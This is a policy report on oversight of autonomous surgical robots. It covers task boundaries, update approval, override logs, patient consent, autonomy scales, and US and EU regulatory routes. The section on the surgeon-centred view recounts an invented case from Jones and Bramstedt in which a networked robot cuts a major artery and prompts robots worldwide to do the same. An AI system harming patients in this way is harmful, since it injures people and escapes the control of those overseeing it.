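# Who should oversee autonomous medical robots: verifying tasks, approving updates, recording overrides and informing patients

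## What autonomous medical robots do and which duties of oversight they create

An autonomous medical robot acts physically on a patient and performs at least one step without continuous human control. Most robots in operating rooms do not meet this definition. The best known, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, moves its instruments only as a surgeon directs them from a console. A much smaller group of robots can perform a step on their own once a clinician has started the machine, such as milling bone, cutting away prostate tissue with a water jet or harvesting hair follicles for transplant. The clinician's role during that step is to watch and intervene if necessary.

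TSolution One, a robot that prepares bone for artificial joints, comes from the oldest line of these machines. It reached orthopaedic surgery in 1992 as Robodoc and took its present name in 2014, when its maker became THINK Surgical. Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, describe using it for knee replacements in Singapore. Software turns a fine CT scan of the patient into a three-dimensional model of the bones. The surgeon chooses an implant and sets its position on that model, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee, and the team pins the thigh bone and shin bone to a frame that joins them rigidly to the robot. The surgeon then marks landmarks on the bones, which the software uses to line up the plan with the actual leg, a step surgeons call registration. The surgeon starts the robot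 and watches with a stop button to hand while its milling cutter makes every planned cut in both bones. The surgeon then takes over again to balance the soft tissues and cement the implant.

The robot cannot tell bone from soft tissue, so the surgeon must keep soft tissue out of the cutter's path and stop the machine if that fails. Errors are also common when the knee lies outside the robot's working range, and sometimes the team cannot fix the problem and finishes by hand. Liow and colleagues abandoned the robot in 10% of their cases and cite a rate of 22% from elsewhere. They report a 3.2% rate of early repeat surgery for technical errors after abandonment, and describe one patient whose shin component sat too far to the side and needed revision at 20 months. Their percentages fit a series of about 31 patients, so the 3.2% is probably that one person. One case cannot establish a rate, but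 it does show that stopping the robot carries its own risk.

### Four duties and the parties who could hold them

A surgeon who saws bone by hand decides on the cut, makes it and is responsible for it. With TSolution One, the surgeon still decides, but a machine makes the cut, guided by software that a company wrote. This division of work creates four duties that do not arise, at least in this form, when a surgeon cuts by hand.

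Somebody has to establish the robot's *task boundary*, the limits within which it may act without continuous control. These limits cover the procedure, the anatomy, the type of patient, the forces and speeds, and the conditions that must be met before the robot acts. For TSolution One, those conditions include a completed registration and a leg that cannot move relative to the robot. *Task verification* means showing, by test or proof, that the robot does its permitted task and stays inside the boundary.

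Somebody also has to decide whether a revised robot may operate on patients. Manufacturers revise robots after sale, and a revision can change how a robot behaves in a situation that the original tests covered. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, cleared the TSolution One knee application in October 2019 and further submissions under the same name in June 2020, November 2020 and April 2021.

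Oversight also includes recording what happens in use. An *override* is a clinician's act that stops, corrects or replaces what the robot is doing or proposes to do. If a surgeon presses the stop button because a tendon has slipped towards the cutter, this protects the patient and provides evidence about where the task boundary should be. That evidence is preserved only if someone keeps an *override log*, a time-stamped record of overrides and the robot's state around the time of each one.

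The last duty is to explain the *residual risk* to patients before they consent. This is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has applied its safety measures. For example, TSolution One has a stop button and a confined cutting space, but a patient still faces some chance of soft-tissue injury or of a switch to manual surgery halfway through.

Several parties could take on these duties. The surgeon is present and knows the patient. The hospital buys the robot, trains the staff and sees every case; EU law calls a body that uses an AI system under its authority the *deployer*. The manufacturer, which the EU AI Act calls the *provider*, knows the software and is legally responsible for the device. The FDA oversees the manufacturer in the United States. In the European Union, a *notified body*, a private organisation that an EU state has designated, assesses devices before sale. These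 parties already overlap in the operating room. Liow and colleagues needed an employee of the manufacturer, THINK Surgical, on site to control the robot, give technical help and clear workspace errors.

Of three competing positions, one keeps oversight duties with the supervising surgeon, another gives them to the manufacturer under a regulator's control, and a third gives them to the hospital and its own experts. All three require describing how much a given robot does by itself, usually on a scale of autonomy.

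### Two scales that share their labels

A level of autonomy grades how much of the deciding and acting a robot does itself. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a six-level scale because medical robots, unlike road vehicles, had no agreed one. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) adapted that scale, with advice from surgeons, into the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR). LASR grades robots from 1 to 5 and keeps Level 0 for surgery without a robot.

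| Level | Six-level scale (2017) | LASR (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy: the robot follows the user's commands. Includes robots that a surgeon steers from a console | No robot |
| 1 | Robot assistance: mechanical guidance or help while the human keeps continuous control | Robot assistance: the surgeon controls every movement directly. Includes robots that a surgeon steers from a console |
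| 2 | Task autonomy: a human starts a specific task and the robot performs it | Task autonomy: the robot runs preprogrammed actions for a task the surgeon selects, using information the surgeon supplies |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy: the system generates strategies and a human selects or approves one | Conditional autonomy: the robot proposes patient-specific strategies, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out and keeps monitoring |
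| 4 | High autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | High-level autonomy: the robot picks the best plan itself, carries it out once the surgeon approves, and can finish without help |
| 5 | Full autonomy: the robot performs an entire operation with no human needed | Full autonomy: the robot plans and performs the whole procedure without prior approval |

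The 2017 scale and LASR use almost identical labels but differ at the lowest levels. A robot that a surgeon steers from a console, such as da Vinci, is Level 0 on the 2017 scale and Level 1 on LASR, so "Level 1" may refer to different kinds of machine in different papers. The robots this report counts as autonomous start at Level 2 on both scales.

At higher levels of autonomy, experts grade the same behaviour differently. A robot that cuts bone to a plan while a clinician watches may be at level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the author. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at LASR Level 3 because its planning software designs a procedure for the individual patient's anatomy. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place robotic bone milling at level 4 of a six-level scale of surgical autonomy because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue once the surgeon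 has validated the plan and registered the anatomy. They put laser eye surgery at level 4 for the same reason, and describe pacemakers, which sense and act for years with no clinician involved, as effectively level 5. In dentistry, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, published in July 2026, applies the 2017 scale to robots that drill the jawbone to a preoperative plan under continuous supervision, and grades them Level 2.

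The grades differ because Gumbs and colleagues look at who performs the physical act, while Lee and colleagues give more weight to who produces the plan. Even by the second criterion, TSolution One's grade is open to doubt. In the Singapore account, the surgeon chooses and positions the implant, using a bone model and a library of parts supplied by the software. LASR Level 3 also requires the robot to monitor the operation and update its strategy, but Liow and colleagues listed changing the plan to meet contingencies as something future versions should allow. The machine they describe looks more like LASR Level 2.

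*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, repeats the LASR finding that 6% of cleared robots reach Level 3 but inaccurately describes them as able to perform tasks such as suturing. The three robots in that 6% mill bone, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles, and none of them sutures.

People propose to attach legal consequences to the levels, but a grade that can differ by two levels depending on the reader is a poor basis for deciding who must test what. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure and that the levels do not capture it. Others want to drop the single number. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends separate reports on what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the workflow can run without input, and which human approves, overrides and stays accountable. *The robotic PIANO* (2026)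 asks for a declaration of each automated function's operating domain, required conditions, failure modes, handover plan, override rights and accountable supervisor. Such a declaration comes close to a written task boundary with a named supervisor, and it is a more specific basis for the four duties than "Level 3".

### How robots reach the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Agler (2026), a deputy director in the agency's device centre, describes the main routes to market in the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*. Under *510(k)*, the route for most moderate-risk (Class II) devices, the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. *De Novo* is for moderate-risk devices with no predicate. The FDA sets special controls for such a device, which can then serve as a predicate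 for others. *Premarket approval*, for high-risk (Class III) devices, requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness directly.

The choice of route greatly affects cost. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey that put the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. They also give 10 months from filing to clearance for 510(k) and 54 months from first contact with the agency to sale for premarket approval, so the two periods are not directly comparable.

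TSolution One took the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019) reproduces the clearance letter and the company's summary. The knee version was cleared as equivalent to a predicate from the same company, the hip-replacement version of the robot. The summary argues that moving from hip to knee raises no new types of safety or effectiveness question. The robot's legal category is "stereotaxic instrument", defined as a rigid frame for positioning probes in the brain or elsewhere in the nervous system. The latest of the four clearances, in a letter from the FDA (2021), keeps the robot in that category and in Class II.

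The company ran a clinical trial of the knee version with 115 patients at several centres. None had any of the seven adverse events that the trial counted. The leg's alignment was more than 3 degrees off the plan in 13.0% of cases, compared with 32% in historical figures for manual surgery. The trial had no randomised control group, so some of that gap may reflect different patients or surgeons. Liow and colleagues report no errors above 3 degrees in their robotic group and 19.4% in their conventional one, but they also note that short- and mid-term studies find no significant difference in knee function. There is good evidence that the robot cuts roughly where planned, but it is much less clear whether patients walk better as a result.

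Under the clearance, the robot implements the plan "under the direction of the surgeon". *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (2021), which reports measurements of the same product, describes its arm as performing the cuts autonomously. Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest that different people are responsible when something goes wrong. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots" since 2015, to stress that the surgeon keeps direct and continuous control. TSolution One does not fit that description while it is milling.

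### What the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023

To count such exceptions, Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in three FDA databases and read 6,445 reports in full. They found 49 distinct surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023, of which 34 were new and 15 were older systems that had gained new clearances. On the LASR scale, 42 robots (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5.

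The seven robots above Level 1 perform different kinds of procedures. The four at Level 2 are Senhance, a system for abdominal surgery with automated camera control; CorPath GRX, which uses automated movements to help steer instruments through blood vessels; AquaBeam, the prostate water jet; and TMINI, a handheld tool from THINK Surgical that compensates for the surgeon's hand movements while preparing a knee. The three at Level 3 are TSolution One, the biopsy robot iSR'obot Mona Lisa and the hair-transplant robot ARTAS iX.

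Forty-four of the 49 robots came to market through 510(k) and five through De Novo. The FDA treated all of them as Class II. All three Level 3 robots used 510(k), while four of the five De Novo robots were at Level 1. The route depends on whether a similar device already exists, and a robot can gain autonomy in small steps, with each version relying on the one before. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on this pattern, which is called predicate creep.

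Only 19 of the robots (39%) had clinical data in or alongside their public files. The share rose with autonomy, from 13 of the 42 robots at Level 1 to three of the four at Level 2 and all three at Level 3. This is mildly reassuring, but Levels 2 and 3 include only seven robots, so one more or one fewer with clinical data would change their shares substantially.

The FDA submissions of two robots, Senhance and the surgical arm Cirq, mentioned machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The makers of three more robots (ARTAS iX, the orthopaedic system CORI and the urology system Artemis) described machine-learning features on their websites, but the robots' FDA summary documents included none. Lee and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. A public summary is not the whole submission, so reviewers may have seen more,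 or the websites may have overstated the features. Either way, a hospital that relied on the public summary could not tell whether a robot it was about to buy used machine learning.

The count has limits. A single researcher screened the records, and the review graded each robot by its most autonomous function. The review left out radiotherapy robots because they make no incision, and its count stops in December 2023.

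### Cleared and experimental robots in late 2026

The overall pattern has not changed since then, but more robots with high autonomy are appearing. Zimmer Biomet (2026), a large maker of joint implants, lists a semi-autonomous knee robot from Monogram Technologies that the FDA cleared by 510(k) in March 2025. In February 2026 the company reported that a fully autonomous version, working under a surgeon's guidance, was in clinical trials. Agler's examples include Maestro, from Moon Surgical, whose machine-learning software recognises instruments in the camera image and moves the camera by itself to keep them centred. Hospitals still use robots of the TSolution One type. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, from March 2026, describes a newer bone-milling system that lets the surgeon revise the plan during the operation. While it cuts, the surgeon still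 has to protect the soft tissue and make sure bone debris is cleared away.

In October 2026, Zimmer Biomet and THINK Surgical (2026) extended a distribution agreement for the handheld TMINI, one of THINK Surgical's less autonomous robots. Surgeon-controlled machines still dominate the news of clearances. In November, the FDA cleared Hugo, a robotic-assisted system from Medtronic (2026), for a range of abdominal operations. US surgeons perform these operations about 3.5 million times a year, counting all methods.

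Companies describe autonomy that their products do not yet offer. In the same month Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", under the motto "transfer surgeon burden, not control". In the small print, the company describes it as an aspirational framework, not a product. The motto implies that surgeons can hand over the burden and keep control, but a surgeon who no longer does the cutting may also be less able to control it.

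In research, soft tissue is harder for autonomous robots than bone because it moves and deforms. *The robotic PIANO* notes that experimental systems have joined sections of intestine under supervision in controlled conditions, but that this does not amount to managing an operation or a patient. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, an August 2026 review of robots that learn by trial and error, found that the work was almost entirely preclinical, mostly in simulations and tissue outside the body, with a few experiments in live pigs and no human trials of the method. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) finds that nobody has reached the top level of the 2017 scale. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), ARPA-H, a US health research agency, has committed up to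 $175.3 million over five years to autonomous surgical robots, including machines that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

US rules for such machines are unsettled. Agler warned developers that adding autonomy can change a device's class, so that a Class II product may need premarket approval. She also listed new risks, including that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. The FDA's September 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots excludes autonomous systems. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported that the agency instead scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December. In the workshop announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss benefits and risks.

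A separate FDA discussion paper on devices with generative AI would base expectations on two measures, clinical significance and level of autonomy. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the paper is a basis for discussion and creates no requirements. If the FDA adopted autonomy as a measure, the disputed classification of bone milling as level 2 or level 4 would affect what the agency expects of robots that perform it.

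Yang and colleagues warned that a robot at Level 5 of their scale, and possibly at Level 4, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggested that the agency certify the robot's design and that the medical establishment license the robot, as it licenses human surgeons. No cleared robot is close to needing this, unless one accepts the grading of Gumbs and colleagues, which places robots that have milled bone for years at these levels.

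### How robots reach the EU market

In the European Union, a medical robot must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR), which requires a notified body to assess all but some low-risk devices. A robot that contains an AI system will also have to satisfy the AI Act of 2024. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the MDR requires a third party to assess that device. Most AI-enabled medical devices meet both conditions, so their manufacturers take on duties that include risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale.

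TSolution One is less certain to fall under the AI Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer outputs from the inputs it receives, whereas the FDA summary describes an arm that follows a predetermined control file. A bone-milling robot could be quite autonomous in the surgeon's sense and fall outside the AI Act, though the MDR would still apply to it in full.

These high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a grace period that matters for robots with long working lives. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until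 it makes a significant design change. The full requirements then apply, including a conformity assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to launch before August 2028 and avoid significant design changes afterwards, even though the software may need correcting.

MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by the device makers' association, argued that the MDR is already rigorous and that a second layer of law adds paperwork without raising the standard. The European Parliament took a similar position, but the Council of member states insisted on parallel requirements and prevailed. The May 2026 agreement allows the European Commission to switch off individual AI Act requirements where the MDR already imposes an equivalent. Until it does, manufacturers must plan to meet both.

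The dispute has moved to the revision of the MDR. The Commission's proposal of December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would make the device rules the main framework, handle AI-specific requirements within the ordinary device assessment, and leave the AI Act only a limited role. In mid-2026 the proposal was still under negotiation, and the supporting technical standards were not ready. Unless the Parliament and the Council adopt it in time, a company that first sells an AI-driven surgical robot in Europe after 2 August 2028 will have to comply with both the MDR and the AI Act from the first unit.

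## The case for keeping the duties with the supervising surgeon

The rules for selling a robot do not settle who is responsible for it during an operation, but surgeons generally say that they are. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, quotes one who told a focus group that responsibility "falls on the shoulders...of the surgeon". *Surgeons' perspectives on liability* reports the same acceptance in six focus groups with 11 surgeons from the EU and seven from the United States, along with scepticism about liability for the makers of AI. Surgeons may accept responsibility because they expect no manufacturer to pay and see little alternative.

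On this view, an autonomous robot is an instrument like a scalpel, and whoever uses it answers for the result. The argument has four premises: the surgeon knows the patient and the operation best; the surgeon can stop the machine; courts and the profession already hold surgeons to account; and patients agree to surgery because they trust a particular person. If all four hold, it seems natural to let the surgeon decide what the robot may do, whether an update is fit for use, what to record and what to tell the patient. Few people defend the argument in this pure form, and the published versions differ in how much they leave to the surgeon.

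### Three published versions

In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) call the surgeon the "final decision-maker in the operating room", even when AI assists. But they trace harm to three sources: the AI system, the clinician and the institution. The system may have learned from biased or incomplete data, or it may score well on a measure that misses what matters. Their example is software that identifies surgical events with 98% accuracy but fails to detect bleeding behind surgical smoke. The clinician may rely too readily on the system (automation bias) or wrongly dismiss it, as when a surgeon who has misread the anatomy rejects a correct finding and cuts the common bile duct. The institution may buy the system without vetting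 it properly and have no audit to detect a decline in its performance.

Hashimoto and colleagues separate authority from liability. The surgeon decides, but a developer can be liable for a defective design or a missing warning, and a hospital for adopting an unsuitable system or failing to install updates. They use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which a patient is harmed only when several layers of defence fail together. In their diagram, an injury follows from two failures by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. They also want a hospital committee to review AI systems, regular audits, and certification for surgeons who use a particular tool. The surgeon would still make the decisions in the operating room and talk with the patient, but others would do much of the verification and updating. In an earlier version of the paper, they disclosed that Hashimoto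 is a consultant for Medtronic, which makes the Hugo robot, though they state plainly that manufacturers can be liable.

A group centred on King's College London leaves more to the surgeon. In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) envisage AI that proposes next steps and estimates each one's chance of a good outcome. The surgeon would choose or modify one, carry it out and instruct the team. In the publisher's news release, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed*, Dasgupta, a urological surgeon, says that surgeons "must continue to be the chief decision-makers".

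One of their reasons is that liability would otherwise be ambiguous, because an error could be the fault of the human, the algorithm or the manufacturer. That is a reason to name somebody in advance, but naming the manufacturer by law would remove the ambiguity just as well. They also expect AI to struggle with emergencies, unusual cases and operations nobody has done before. This may be right today but could become less true as the technology improves. Their better reason is that the surgeon generally has the best access to what is happening in the operation and understands it best.

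Granados and colleagues cite evidence against their own position, including research in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, with the poorest results in decision-making. They also warn that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker can cause catastrophes by failing to address colleagues' concerns. Yet they would protect the chain of command by limiting what the AI shows each team member according to role, and a nurse whose screen omits a warning cannot raise it with the surgeon.

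Jones and Bramstedt (2026) make the most restrictive version of this case in *The Bot is Up!*. Jones is a paediatric surgeon, and Bramstedt heads bioethics at the drug company Roche, which also pays Jones as an ethics adviser. They start from the precautionary principle, "better safe than sorry", and call a surgeon in the loop "ethically necessary". For now, they would bar fully autonomous surgery. Their framework is called HOT-Bot, for Humane, Oversight and Transparency. Oversight requires that the surgeon can override or stop the robot at any time, that the label states this requirement, and that the surgeon keeps ultimate accountability.

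Jones and Bramstedt illustrate the danger with two invented cases. In the first, with no surgeon in the loop, a highly autonomous robot completes the planned operation but misses a treatable tumour nearby. Six months later the patient falls ill and the tumour is much larger. A watching surgeon might well have seen it, so this case supports their view. In the second, a fully autonomous robot connected to the internet cuts a major artery and vein during a hernia repair and prompts robots around the world to do the same, which could endanger more than 50,000 patients. The surgeon at each table would have only a moment to prevent the cut and would not know that the fault was global. A manufacturer that could disable every robot at once would do more good. Much of HOT-Bot falls to developers, who have to build in the stop function, limit the robot's autonomy and write the label.

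### How far the four premises reach

A surgeon knows things about a patient that a manufacturer can't, such as how an old injury has changed the anatomy. The surgeon needs that knowledge to judge whether the patient falls within the robot's task boundary, but it helps much less with setting the boundary or checking the software. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that surgeons often cannot assess the data behind an AI system or fully question its reasoning, so they prioritize certified training in a system's known failures over repeated practice. Practice is also a slow way to find rare faults. If a robot fails once in 500 operations, a surgeon who uses it 100 times a year will see the failure once every five years on average, and may attribute it to bad luck.

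The power to stop the robot protects the patient only if the surgeon notices the error in time and can then finish the operation safely by hand. Experiments on intervention times can test the first condition. The Singapore surgeons had to meet the second when they abandoned TSolution One. Hashimoto and colleagues and Congdon both raise the worry that surgeons who rely on AI will lose skill. If so, surgeons will become less able to finish operations by hand as robots take over more of the work.

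Accountability already falls heavily on surgeons. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool. Judges have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, reasoning that a doctor must verify critical information independently. The "learned intermediary" doctrine also favors holding doctors responsible. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) explains that the doctrine limits what patients can recover from a manufacturer that has given adequate information about a device's risks. These precedents make it easier to enforce the surgeon's responsibility, but they are an uncertain guide to autonomous robots. Doctors can usually take time to check a diagnosis that software suggests, but a surgeon cannot independently check a cut while the robot is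 making it.

The profession also does not agree that surgeons should carry the responsibility alone. In an Irish survey, *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, most respondents in each group, including consultants, trainees and medical students, wanted several parties to share responsibility for complications. Among surgical trainees, 71.1% were moderately to extremely concerned about liability, while 64.3% of consultants were slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Surgeons are also poorly placed to influence a robot's design. Congdon cites a 2026 *JAMA* article that describes their part in governing AI tools as scattered, with many surgical societies lacking a standing liaison with regulators while developers are always present.

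Patients' trust is a good reason for the surgeon to lead the conversation about risk, but it does not qualify the surgeon to vouch for software. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, suggest that a surgeon who cannot answer a patient's questions about the robot should bring in an engineer who can. They expect this to preserve the patient's trust because the surgeon is being open about what he or she does not know.

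### Meaningful human control

Ficuciello and colleagues also give the most careful account of what a supervising surgeon must be able to do. They take the term "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not meaningfully control the weapon. By the same reasoning, a surgeon meaningfully controls a robot only if they have enough time and information to form a judgment and act on it. The requirements depend on the robot's level of autonomy, which Ficuciello and colleagues classify using the six-level scale of 2017.

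| Level (2017 scale) | What the robot does | What the surgeon must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's hand while scaling movements and removing tremor | See whether the movements match the surgeon's intention, and correct them if not |
| 1 | Guides instruments along a path or keeps them out of forbidden regions, sometimes against the surgeon's intention | Override the robot's correction, with enough time and information to decide |
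| 2 | Performs a task that the surgeon has selected | Monitor hands-free and override promptly |
| 3 | Generates a strategy for the task | Understand the reasons for the strategy, compare it with alternatives, and approve or reject it in time |

They leave out Levels 4 and 5 as too speculative. At Level 3, they think robots may need software that explains their proposals, especially if the robots learned their strategies from data.

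Robots at the same level of autonomy can need different amounts of supervision. Ficuciello and colleagues compare Robodoc, the earlier name of TSolution One, with the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research system that has sewn pig intestine together. Both can perform a Level 2 task. Robodoc's software can measure rigid bone precisely and predict what will change as the robot cuts. Intestine shifts with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon supervising STAR has to check more often and also judge how well the robot is adapting to unpredicted changes. Giving every supervisor of a Level 2 robot the same duties would require too little of some or too much of others.

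The approach is difficult to apply where robots could bring the greatest benefit. Few surgeons can join very small blood vessels by hand, and a robot that did so could let less expert surgeons offer the operation. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, less expert surgeons cannot supervise it properly. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could solve this but do not settle the question.

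One practical way to apply meaningful control is to require approval just before any irreversible step. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) describes a design for a small robot that would move through the uterus by itself but wait for a physician's approval before cutting tissue or placing an implant. The ten clinicians and engineers the researchers interviewed considered physician supervision essential. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had already presented the robot as supervised and no prototype exists. The rule is also hard to apply to bone milling, where every cut is irreversible and one approval at the start covers them all.

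Ficuciello and colleagues allow one exception to human control. If an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, bursts, a robot might stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could, and the patient could die while it waited for approval. They propose a new level of autonomy between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", in which a robot may plan and carry out a narrow emergency task without anyone's permission. Under a milder arrangement, the robot would start by default and the surgeon would have a short time to veto it. No robot had this kind of autonomy in 2019, but the stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding are meant for a related emergency. The exception shows that human control matters here mainly because it protects patients, and that it may be set aside when it harms them. The limits of the task also become more important, because whoever defines the emergency has in effect made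 the surgeon's decision in advance.

### The principle of trust in Swiss criminal law

Surgeons already depend on people whose work they cannot fully check. Swiss criminal law allows for this through the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), which courts first developed for road traffic. Each member of a team is mainly responsible for their own part and may assume that the others are acting carefully, unless there are concrete signs otherwise. A surgeon can rely on the anaesthetist in this way, but must select, instruct and monitor nurses and assistants, without having to watch them constantly.

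No Swiss statute or judgment settles whether a surgeon may rely on a robot in the same way, but De Snaijer's *Trusting Robots* concludes that the surgeon currently may not. A robot cannot commit a crime, so if the surgeon were entitled to trust it, there might be nobody to hold responsible. The surgeon must therefore monitor the robot and be able to take over. Ignoring an alert without understanding it is negligent, and overruling an alert the surgeon does understand requires a valid, documented reason. A surgeon who could not finish the operation if the robot failed is at fault for taking it on.

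A surgeon is not negligent if a careful surgeon could not have regained control in time to prevent the injury, and a malfunction may make the manufacturer or the person in charge of maintenance criminally responsible. De Snaijer nevertheless concludes that surgeons are liable for all possible injury unless the robot disobeys instructions or fails completely. That seems too broad, since it includes injuries that no careful surgeon could have prevented. The worry about conflicting pressures is more convincing, because once a robot becomes part of standard care, a surgeon may be liable both for using it when it causes injury and for operating without it when it would have been safer.

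De Snaijer's solution is "certification-based trust". A surgeon could rely on a robot that a competent authority had certified as safe, for example through the European CE mark, and would have to distrust one still in trials. The surgeon would still have to monitor the operation, respond to signs of trouble and inform the patient, but would not have to check every small movement.

This would make the surgeon's position more realistic, but it would also change who provides the assurance. Surgeons can trust colleagues partly because a careless anaesthetist can be punished. With a certificate, the surgeon's protection would depend instead on how well the manufacturer and the assessing body had tested the robot. De Snaijer suggests that surgeons should arguably be able to rely on certification even when a robot that learns behaves unpredictably. A certificate is least informative in that case,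 because the robot may no longer behave as it did when the assessors examined it.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to keeping the duties with the surgeon is that surgeons may take the blame for accidents they had little control over. Madeleine Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when a complex automated system has an accident, its human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

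Jamjoom and colleagues looked for this pattern in public opinion. In 2020 they asked 2,191 people in 78 countries to choose the party most responsible for harm in five invented cases. When a surgeon operated a robot remotely and a major blood vessel was cut, 67.6% blamed that surgeon. When a surgeon correctly programmed a robot to place spinal screws and supervised while it misplaced one, 63.4% blamed the manufacturer. When a robot performed a technically successful hip replacement that a surgeon had recommended, but the patient was left in worse pain, 45.6% blamed the surgeon. Even when the robot made all the decisions, 33.4% blamed the surgeon, 36.7% the manufacturer and 23.3% the hospital.

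The last two results support Elish's idea, as Jamjoom and colleagues say, but only modestly. One surgeon had recommended and supervised the hip replacement, and the other had referred the patient to the robot, so both had played a part in the patient's care. Respondents could name only one party unless they chose "other" and explained, so the results probably understate how many wanted to divide the blame. Respondents also came through social media and a website that paid them a dollar each, so they may not represent the public. In the spinal-screw case, which most resembles the autonomous robots now in use, a clear majority blamed the manufacturer.

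*Robotic surgery*, a survey of public perceptions, similarly found that 61.8% of respondents blamed the manufacturer for a freak malfunction outside the doctor's control. In that survey, people without medical jobs were more likely to blame the doctor, whereas in the international survey, healthcare workers were slightly more likely than others to blame the surgeon. Neither survey shows how a court would decide, and the precedents that Hashimoto and colleagues describe suggest that surgeons face more legal risk than public opinion alone would imply.

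Defenders reply that responsibility should follow control. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) identifies responsibility and control as one of seven main themes in 66 publications. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that a surgeon may be responsible for harm that more careful supervision could have prevented. A surgeon who supervised properly can rebut the accusation, and responsibility may then pass to someone else. The Swiss exception for unavoidable harm works in much the same way.

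The reply is fair in principle, but it depends on evidence of what the robot displayed, how long the surgeon had to react and what the surgeon did. Without an override log, there may be little evidence beyond the memories of the people in the room. Even when the evidence shows that the surgeon was not at fault, an injured patient still needs someone to answer for the robot. Supporters of the surgeon-centred view can meet that need only by assigning part of the responsibility to the manufacturer or the hospital.

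## The case for giving the duties to the manufacturer under a regulator's control

The manufacturer is the obvious party to answer for the robot because it chose the sensors, wrote the software and ran the tests. It can also learn from many hospitals. If 200 surgeons each use the robot 100 times a year, the company could hear of a one-in-500 fault 40 times a year and recognise a pattern that no single surgeon would see.

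Supporters of this view would have the manufacturer verify the robot's task, test and release updates, keep the records and write the account of residual risk. A public authority would check the manufacturer's work. The surgeon would follow the manufacturer's instructions and deal with whatever happens during the procedure.

### From knowledge to responsibility

The argument infers the manufacturer's responsibility from what it can see, and that inference needs defending. Discovering a flaw in a robot's software would not make a university researcher responsible for compensating injured patients. The manufacturer is different because it can correct the flaw, chose to sell the robot and profits from it. Having to pay for injuries would also give it a financial reason to look for faults early.

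The manufacturer does not automatically know everything either. It learns of those 40 faults only if hospitals report them or the robots transmit their records. A legislature can also require one party to give information to another, for instance by making companies disclose test data, so the manufacturer's better knowledge might justify only a duty to share it.

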